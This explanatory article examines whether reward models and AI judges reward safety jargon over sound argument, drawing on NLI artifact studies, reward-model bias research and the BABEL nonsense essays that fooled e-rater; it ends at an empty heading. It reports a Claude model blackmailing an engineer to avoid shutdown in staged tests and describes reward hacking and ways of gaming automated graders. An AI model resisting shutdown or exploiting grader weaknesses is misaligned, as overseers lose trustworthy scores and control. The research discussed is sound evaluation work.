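# Do reward models and AI judges score alignment reasoning by its vocabulary?

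## Reward models, AI judges and the question of vocabulary

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to evaluate far more answers than people can mark. They therefore leave much of the marking to *graders*, which are learned systems that score, rank or label text. Two kinds of grader do most of the marking. A *reward model* is a network that developers train on preferences between pairs of answers so that it can give any answer a numerical score. An *AI judge* is a language model that follows written instructions to score, compare or label text.

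Some of the text that reward models and AI judges now score is *alignment reasoning*, which is writing that argues about safe or ethical conduct or about AI safety research. Examples include a chatbot's explanation of a refusal, a moral argument and a proposal for a safety experiment. The *substance* of such a text is the claims, evidence and inferences that make it right or wrong. Its *surface vocabulary* is the words and stock phrases that a writer could add or replace without changing what the text claims or how it argues. The question is whether the scores depend on the substance or the surface vocabulary. Developers use these scores to train further models and to choose between safety methods, so scoring errors can affect both.

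### How a reward model learns a score

Training starts from preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the dataset records one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, connects these numbers to the choices:

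P(R1 preferred to R2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) across the dataset, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This penalty is large when the rejected response has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen one scores much higher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a typical recipe, which starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters and trains it for one pass through the human preference pairs.

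Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities in this formula, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the use of a single score among the method's limitations, since one number has to cover every dimension of quality and a gain in one can offset a loss in another. For example, polished writing can make up for a false step in the reasoning.

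The penalty does not depend on why the annotator chose a response. Suppose that a reward model were a weighted sum of features of the text, one of which was whether the word "robust" appeared. Training would raise the weight on that feature whenever the chosen response contained the word and the rejected one did not, and lower it in the opposite case, whether or not the annotator had noticed the word. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task asks about, is called a *shortcut*.

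### Judges that work from instructions

An AI judge can do without preference data of its own. The same textbook reprints a well-known prompt for comparing two chatbot answers. It tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to finish with A, B or a tie. Other prompts ask for a score on a scale, or for a label such as "criterion met". Many include a *rubric*, the written criteria for the grade. Scoring by rubric is now standard for open-ended evaluation, according to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*

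A rubric narrows the judge's question, but the order of its score options and the wording of its criteria can also affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to favour score options at particular positions in the rubric's list. Zhu and Lazar took pairs of criteria that made the same moral point, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, and had a judge apply both to the same response. The judge was less likely to mark the philosopher's version as met.

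Reward models and AI judges overlap. Wu's survey of the field, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), counts models that write a critique as "generative" reward models. Developers also use AI judges to train reward models. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compared pairs of replies, and its choices became the training data for a preference model, whose scores then served as the reward.

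### Where graders meet alignment reasoning

During training, graders' scores determine which examples of safety reasoning a model learns from. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which a model writes out reasoning that refers to the company's safety policies before it answers. A reward model with access to those policies filters the training examples. It also scores answers during reinforcement learning, when the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning.

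In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried both kinds of grader as filters for training data. They wanted to stop a Claude model from taking unethical options in staged dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to an AI judge, the assistant had not taken the unethical option. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, and filtering by a preference model's score did worse. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%. The judge had checked what the assistant did, not how well it argued. But a result like this gives developers a reason to collect many ethical explanations, and they then need a grader that can tell whether an explanation is good or just well phrased.

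Judges also score finished models. In an audit with the tool Petri, one model holds a long conversation with the model under test, and a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for how concerning the behaviour is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used these ratings to compare ways of filtering training data. Its forecast-based filtering scored 0.12 points better than dropping half of the data, and no different from leaving the data unfiltered. With margins this small, even a slight effect of wording on the ratings could change the ranking if one method altered how the model phrases things. *MoReBench* (2025) uses labels instead of ratings, with a judge deciding whether a model's reasoning meets each of 23,018 expert-written criteria across 1,000 moral dilemmas.

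The newest tests use research arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory and philosophy, rated them by hand, and compared models' ratings with their own. An enlarged version of the dataset makes up 60% of the index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) built to track such abilities, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. In August 2026, the best model scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose between safety research proposals. Both projects use expert opinion as the answer key because there is no practical way to check which answer is right.

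### A plain argument and a technical one

Consider two short arguments about whether a model is ready for release.

> We trained the model on scenes very like the ones in the safety test, so the fact that it now passes does not tell us much. It may have learned only how to behave in those scenes. Before we rely on it, we should see what it does in situations unlike any in its training.

> Our threat model centres on agentic misalignment. Following targeted fine-tuning on the evaluation distribution, the model shows a zero failure rate across all scenarios. This establishes that its values are robust under distributional shift and that it will remain corrigible in deployment.

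A threat model is an account of what could go wrong and how. "Robust" means that good behaviour survives a change of conditions, and a "corrigible" system does not resist correction or shutdown. The technical argument is written fluently in these terms, but its conclusion does not follow, because success on practised scenarios does not prove good conduct elsewhere. An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues supports the plain argument. When they trained a model on scenarios like those in their test, its test score improved, but its misconduct on separate automated audits did not fall.

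If a grader gave the technical text the higher score, vocabulary would be only one possible explanation, because the texts also differ in confidence and one of them reports good news. Two more versions would help to separate these influences. One puts the sound argument in technical terms: "Performance on the training distribution is weak evidence of robustness, so we need held-out evaluations." The other puts the flawed argument in everyday words: "It passed the test we trained it for, so we can trust it anywhere." A grader that scores substance will rate both cautious versions above both confident ones.

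### Data, grader and trained model

The complaint that a grader "rewards jargon" combines three claims: certain words tend to appear with good labels in the grader's training data, those words raise the grader's scores, and a model trained on those scores learns to produce the words. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim about data can be tested by counting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. These pairs came from a general collection, not specifically from safety arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own dataset, which does cover AI safety. Its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while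 the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways" by picking up such differences. A partial-input baseline, a classifier that gets only part of the input, can show how well such cues alone predict the labels.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a 54.4% tilt toward jargon could grow. A reward model whose only input was whether a response contained jargon would fit those pairs best by giving jargon a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. Most real differences in quality would outweigh that bonus. But if two responses were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would win every time, because the comparison depends only on which score is higher.

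To find out whether an actual grader has learned such a bonus, someone has to change the words, hold the argument fixed and compare the scores. Counts in the grader's training data cannot settle the question. Neither can a correlation between jargon and the grader's scores, since, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, features of a text tend to occur together.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge, built on the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, that rated critiques from the dataset of Cooper and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, it gave top marks (0.9 or more out of 1) to 29% of the model-written critiques that experts had considered junk, but to only 10% of the equally bad human-written ones. This gap looks like a preference for fluent machine prose, but the ratings hardly changed when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, either before or after fine-tuning. Part of the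 gap may come from the dataset, whose builders used AI judges to select model-written critiques, including some that judges overrated. The rewriting result is evidence against dependence on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out every stylistic influence, because paraphrase can leave a confident tone in place.

To test the claim about the trained model, researchers would have to optimise a model against the grader, count the terms in its output before and after, and check whether its arguments had improved as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models may come to write jargon that gives a superficial impression of expertise, but their experiments test only the graders. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* leaves the training run as a next step and predicts trouble with *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's weaknesses.

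Training against a biased grader may not produce a biased model, because reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, and some other way to get a high score may be easier to find. A model that uses many safety terms may have learned them from example transcripts, such as the ethical explanations in Anthropic's experiments, rather than from a grader that rewarded them.

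### When a term carries content

Graders should sometimes score vocabulary. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, the judge scores terminology as one of ten dimensions, which also include the correctness of the result and the legal grounding. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) treat an argument's rhetorical quality as separate from its logical and dialectic quality, and a grader assessing rhetoric should respond to wording.

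Precise terms can also be part of an argument's substance. Replacing "corrigible" with "obedient" changes the claim, because a corrigible system might decline an order and still accept correction and shutdown. Even in the flawed argument above, "corrigible" adds a claim, but nothing supports it. Whether a word is surface vocabulary therefore depends on its role in the sentence, and no fixed list of words will be right in every case.

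Not every bad grade comes from vocabulary. Cooper and colleagues discuss an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". A second critique opens with the same sentence but finds the hidden "ought" in the premise that her beliefs are all true. The experts rated the first critique at or near 0 overall, because reporting a belief is purely descriptive, and the second at or near 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 for strength. The researchers attribute this to the model reaching a conclusion without much thought. The two critiques share most of their vocabulary, so a preference for certain words would not explain the mistake.

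People who know a field use more of its terms. Imagine 50 arguments by specialists, of which 80% are sound, and 50 by novices, of which 30% are sound. Suppose that a technical term appears in 70% of the specialists' texts and 20% of the novices', and that within each group its use is unrelated to soundness. A perfect grader, which ignores the term and passes only the sound arguments and all of them, would pass 31 of the 45 texts that contain the term (69%) and 24 of the 55 that do not (44%). Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the grader favored the term.

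## Inference classifiers that answered without the premise

Natural language inference is a useful precedent for graders because its researchers found ways to detect labels that follow from wording, then argued for years over what that proves. Each example in the task has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a system has to label the relation between them. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true (contradiction). Someone who saw only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which gets about one label in three right.

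In 2018 two teams found that simple classifiers did far better than that. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection drawn from more varied sources, fastText scored between 52% and 54%, against a majority baseline of about 35%.

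Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network that was given only the hypothesis. It beat the majority baseline on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset, which other researchers had generated automatically from annotations of who did what in a sentence, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

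### How annotators gave the labels away

The builders of SNLI showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked for one hypothesis per label. The workers had to invent many sentences, and they fell into habits. An easy way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that nobody is there or that the person is asleep. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word points to a label with a simple ratio:

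p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

For contradiction, the ratio was 1.00 for "Nobody" and 0.88 for "sleeping". To write an entailment, workers often made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal, a guitar into an instrument or an exact number into "at least". To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a detail the caption left open, such as a purpose, a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". Gururangan and colleagues suspect the instructions encouraged some of this. The example about the two dogs in SNLI's guidelines already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

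Researchers call such patterns *annotation artifacts*, and sentence length is another example. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. These patterns don't make any individual label wrong. A hypothesis that says nobody is there does contradict a caption about two hikers. A person who checked the examples one at a time would find nothing to correct, because the pattern appears only when someone counts across the whole dataset.

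Hypothesis-only classifiers can also pick up on grammar and general knowledge, which have little to do with give-away words. In one of the ten datasets, software had replaced a word in each sentence with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements tended to break the grammar as well as change the meaning. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 38% of those it had wrongly labelled as entailed. In another dataset, general knowledge was often enough. The network correctly accepted that some experts "were sentient" and rejected the same statement about a campaign. A high score can therefore reflect both artifacts and facts that a competent reader would also use.

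Language models now do much of the writing that crowd workers used to do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. A hypothesis-only classifier built on the language model BERT scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. A classifier trained only on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, so the patterns in GPT-4's writing partly matched those in the workers'. This is a reason to be cautious about any grading dataset in which a language model was instructed to write the good and bad examples.

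### From the dataset to the model

A model that gets both the premise and the hypothesis could learn to compare them, even if clues in the hypothesis were often enough to predict the label. To test whether these full models relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. A model that only reproduced fastText's answers would have scored zero on the hard examples, and some of those examples may be hard for other reasons, such as a doubtful label.

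A more direct test is to change the premise and see whether the answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise by hand so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise had the girl walking an ox through a green field, and the new one has the ox carrying her across the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

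A RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on SNLI gave the new correct label in about 73% of 300 such cases. A bag-of-words classifier with access to both sentences did so in 16%. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise, but not equally well in all cases. It was right in 90% of those that changed from contradiction to entailment and only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a high score shows that a model might be ignoring the context, but not whether it is.

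In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test without rewriting anything, by replacing the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI switched in only 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, another inference dataset, models switched at least 97% of the time.

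The reading comprehension results make it hard to conclude that a full model relies on only part of its input just because a classifier does well with that part. Classifiers given partial input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, a wider margin than on MultiNLI. Yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when Elazar and colleagues swapped part of the input. Low partial-input scores were a better guide, since full models nearly always used the whole input where the partial-input classifier beat the majority baseline by less than 10 points.

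The behaviour on MultiNLI was also easy to correct. Completely unrelated sentence pairs are probably rare in its training data, since workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular premise. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly mismatched pairs labelled "neutral", a T5 model's switching rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so a standard test set would not have revealed the change.

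They found something similar with GPT-3, which they prompted rather than fine-tuned on the datasets. Its switching rate on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three per label, even though the examples improved its accuracy. Developers who add graded examples to an AI judge's prompt have reason to check for the same effect.

### Shortcuts that involve both sentences

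A dataset can also contain shortcuts that no partial-input baseline will find. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The code A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F and neutral if it contained D. Other codes worked the same way, and no single code word gave away the label. A model given both sentences could score 100% by learning the code, without understanding any English. In the strictest version, the examples consist only of the code words, and a classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than chance.

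A milder case appears in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised that to 74.6%. One of the newly solved examples paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the single word "camera". That word doesn't show that the hypothesis is false, but the classifier answered "contradiction", apparently because similar training examples paired crying children with captions about children smiling at a camera.

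The best-known shortcut of this kind is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", that rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

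McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS in which the rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer half of the time. Four models, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule was right, but when it was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, where chance would be 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers found HANS difficult too, but they did about equally well on both kinds of example (75% and 77% correct), so they were probably not following the rule.

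These results are compatible with those of Srikanth and Rudinger, because a model that uses the premise only to check for shared words can still pass a test in which the premise changes. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could do almost perfectly on their test, because randomly paired sentences share few words. Models seem to rely on overlap mainly because of their training data. After McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training set by about 8% with 30,000 examples in the style of HANS, most of the models did very well on new examples of the same types.

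Reward models can have a similar word-overlap bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes it among five stylistic biases and measures it as the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the user's query. Alignment reasoning may have more text to copy from, since the grader's input can include a safety policy or a rubric. If a grader gave extra credit for repeating the policy's phrases, a classifier that saw only the responses could miss this bias completely.

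### The same test for AI judges

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, apply these methods to AI judges that read the logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks step by step, and name the step where a run went wrong. A word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation picked out the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another agent, even though finding the mistake should require comparing steps. For example, when an agent declares a book ready to be placed, the statement is wrong only because the agent never found the book, which is shown in an earlier step.

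The game-playing agent's runs contained an even simpler clue. The benchmark's builders had created the errors by inserting an instruction at one step, and the logs contain no written reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. To see which judges used this clue, Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning about the task, which moved the clue without moving the error.

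GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which received only instructions, started at just under 60% and lost 4 and 9 points. Small Qwen models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% on the original logs and lost between 31 and 99 points. The new text itself accounts for little of this loss, since one of the Qwen models lost only 4.5 points on it before fine-tuning.

All of these judges saw the same clue in the same logs, but only those trained on the labels came to depend on it. A reward model always learns from labels of this kind, so a strong partial-input baseline on its training data is a more serious warning than it would be for a judge never trained on that data. The prompted judges had not learned this shortcut, though they may have used others, and they were much less accurate.

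Sometimes the label is partly a convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying failed runs from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of them. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step does very well. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance. Tests of research judgment that use expert opinion as the answer key could have a similar weakness if the experts share a rating habit unrelated to quality.

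### Predicting a grader's choices

To apply the method to a grader, a researcher would have it choose between many pairs of responses and then train a second, simpler classifier to predict those choices without seeing the prompts. A version that uses only word counts can have the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(grader prefers response 1) = σ(Σ b_w × (n_1w − n_2w))

Here n_1w and n_2w are the counts of word w in the two responses, and b_w is the weight the classifier learns for that word. The test pairs should come from prompts the classifier has not trained on, since otherwise it could score well by memorising topics.

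A classifier that predicts the annotators' choices describes only the training data, as does the 54.4% figure for jargon from Bharadwaj and colleagues. One that predicts the grader's choices describes the grader's behaviour but cannot identify its cause.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose experts have compared 1,000 pairs of safety arguments and marked the sounder argument in each. In 750 pairs the sounder argument also contains more technical terms, and in the other 250 it contains fewer. The simple rule is to choose the argument with more technical terms.

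| Grader (invented) | Sounder choices, 750 pairs where the rule is right | Sounder choices, 250 pairs where the rule is wrong | Choices that the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts terms only | 750 | 0 | 100% |
| Follows substance only | 750 | 250 | 75% |
| Mixed | 690 | 140 | 80% |

The rule predicts 75% of the choices of a grader that ignores terms, so a figure of 75% would be no evidence against a grader. The mixed grader's 80% is not very different. It is more informative to split the pairs by whether the rule is right. The mixed grader is right in 92% of the pairs where the rule is right and in 56% of the other 250. Gururangan and colleagues found the same pattern with their easy and hard examples, and this result is open to the same doubt, since the 250 pairs may include sound arguments that are hard to follow for reasons unrelated to terminology. Ruling that out would require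 rewording the arguments and scoring them again.

Comparing overall accuracy would be even less informative, because two systems can get the same score in quite different ways. The comparison therefore has to be made pair by pair. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of the errors were found by both. The classifier did best on errors that researchers had planted, and GPT-4.1 did better on those that agents had made on their own.

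Unlike a hypothesis, which has no correct label without its premise, a response can be good or bad on its own. A moral argument that contradicts itself is poor whatever the user asked. A capable language model that saw only the responses might therefore predict a grader's choices by following the reasoning, so its success would not be evidence of a shortcut. Predicting the choices from word counts alone is a stricter test, because shuffling the words destroys almost any argument but leaves the counts unchanged. Word counts still reflect some substance, since a response that never mentions the main risk will lack the words for it.

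### Reward models with the prompt swapped

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, studied how much a reward model's preferences depend on the prompt. In a typical preference dataset, each pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so a model can lower its training loss while ignoring the prompt. The researchers tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets. They compared the gap between the two responses' scores under the original prompt with the gap under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred around their original values. This is hard to justify for many pairs, because a response that was better only for the original prompt should lose its lead when the prompt changes.

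They then split the reward into a part that depends on both the prompt x and the response y, and a part that depends on the response alone:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

For two responses, let Δ be the gap in total reward under a particular prompt. The prompt-free gap, Δ_free, is the number for which the average of σ(Δ − Δ_free) over possible prompts equals 1/2. Subtracting it leaves a gap that favours neither response on average. As an invented example, suppose there are two equally likely prompts. If the first response leads by 3 points under one prompt and by 1 under the other, the prompt-free gap is 2. If it leads by 2 under one and trails by 2 under the other, the prompt-free gap is 0 and the whole preference depends on the prompt.

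Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs. A small reward model trained normally on it soon developed a large prompt-free gap favouring longer responses. When they prioritised pairs with small prompt-free gaps during training, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

In another experiment, they copied half of the pairs in a dataset, added a request for the shortest or longest possible answer to each copied prompt, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses to match the request. A model that used the prompts could have learned from both versions. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 52.0% on the original pairs alone to 46.4% when the copies were added, and the model favoured the responses that people had originally rejected. With the new method, accuracy was 51.6%.

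These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a reward model that neglects the prompt, but they are weaker evidence about vocabulary. Mao and colleagues note that a simple sum of two parts may not suit every reward model. The prompt-free part also covers everything about a response that stays the same across prompts, including its length, tone, terminology and soundness of reasoning. A large prompt-free gap is suspicious in question answering, where the question determines what counts as a good answer. It is less suspicious for a self-contained argument about AI safety, because most of the argument's merits and faults don't depend on the prompt.

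Another approach is to design the test so that the right answer cannot be identified from the responses alone. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, has a language model write a separate prompt for each of several responses, describing a situation that the response fits best. Each response is therefore the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the others. The instructions forbid naming the intended response's stylistic traits in the prompt, which removes the most obvious clue. But a prompt written to suit a particular response may still share words with it, and a reward model could choose correctly by matching those words.

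## Essay-scoring software and nonsense essays

Software was scoring arguments in high-stakes exams long before anyone trained a reward model on a chatbot's answers. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate school, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. The GRE asked for two essays, one taking a position on an issue and one criticising a short argument. Critics found that e-rater gave high scores to meaningless essays. ETS has published a description of how e-rater calculates its scores, so the effect of vocabulary is easier to see than in a neural network.

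### What e-rater measured

Ellis Page, who pioneered automated scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not determine whether a writer had chosen an apt word. But it could count the words that were not on a list of common words, and Page expected students with better diction to use more of these uncommon words. He called the quality he wanted to measure a "trin", for intrinsic, and the countable substitute a "prox", for approximation.

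*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version of the program with ten such stand-ins. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. "Organization" reflects how many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay the software can identify, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and "development" is the average length of those parts. Two more measure how rare the essay's words are in general English and how many letters they have. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each score level. None of the ten measures whether the essay's claims are true or its conclusions follow.

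The program combines the features in a weighted average:

score = a + b × Σ w_j z_j

Here z_j is the distance of feature j from its average, in standard deviations, and w_j is its weight. The constants a and b give the scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. The weights can come from a regression on human scores or from expert judgment. Organization and development generally had the largest weights, not vocabulary. But a weighted average gives full credit even for a value that no sensible writer would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each standard deviation of word length adds 0.1 points. An essay whose average word length is five standard deviations above the mean gains half a point, however odd it sounds.

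Rare words were a reasonable stand-in for essay quality because essays that use them tend to get higher scores from human raters. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* reports that word frequency was among the three best predictors of raters' scores for student essays, while none of 26 measures of cohesion correlated with those scores. Rare words may predict higher scores only because students who argue well know more of them, like the specialists in the earlier example.

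Agreement with human raters also did not show that the program measured the right things. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that considers only essay length can match human scores almost as well as a second human can, but would clearly not be valid.

### Nonsense in learned words

In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built a program to exploit these stand-ins. The Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of long, rare words in more or less grammatical sentences. One of its essays, supposedly about theatre and money, includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the team needed only four weeks of weekly meetings, and that the essays got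 high scores from all four scoring programs the team could access.

The team's e-rater scores came from an official practice website, where the software scored essays without a human rater. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists 38 of them, on a scale from 1 to 6. Sixteen essays got a 6, eighteen got a 5 and four got a 4. The automated feedback on top-scoring essays praised their "clear and insightful position". Sorting the essays by length gives this picture:

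| Length of BABEL essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 words | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 998 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All the essays used the same kind of vocabulary, so the differences between the rows reflect length more than vocabulary. Perelman made each longer essay by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together, which would ruin most real arguments.

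These scores show that an essay could get a 6 from e-rater without meaning anything. We can't tell from them how much of the score came from the advanced vocabulary, because the essays were also long, divided into paragraphs and free of spelling mistakes. Scoring a version in plain words would have helped to answer that, since it would have been just as meaningless. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) notes that BABEL's question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense as "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?"

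Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for five exam tasks and scored them with the 2014 version of e-rater, which gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammaticality lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks, but made little or no difference on the other two.

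### Replacing words in real essays

A fairer test of vocabulary is to change only some of the words in a real student's essay. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) did this at ETS with GRE essays in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. According to Cahill and colleagues, a program replaced up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student might do after memorising a list. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction scored higher.

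Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay. Rounding may also have hidden small gains. If the scores were whole numbers, as on the practice website, and the unrounded scores were evenly spread, adding 0.15 points to every essay would change only 15% of the reported scores. The result therefore rules out a large bonus for rare words at this proportion, but not a small one for every essay. It also suggests that BABEL's scores depended on much more than a few impressive words.

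Random substitution is also difficult to interpret because a rarer synonym is often the wrong word. A careful human reader might lower an essay's score for using "boisterous" where the writer meant "loud". An unchanged score could therefore mean either that vocabulary didn't affect the program's scoring or that the program failed to detect the misused words. Later experiments on rewording try to avoid this problem by having a language model or a person rewrite the whole passage.

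In a 2001 experiment, also described by Cahill and colleagues, ETS invited experts in writing and language technology to write essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low. The experts found it easier to get an undeserved high score. Some succeeded with sophisticated words and phrases that signal an argument's structure, and others by repeating the same paragraphs. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), who ran the experiment, report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

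### Human raters and a nonsense detector

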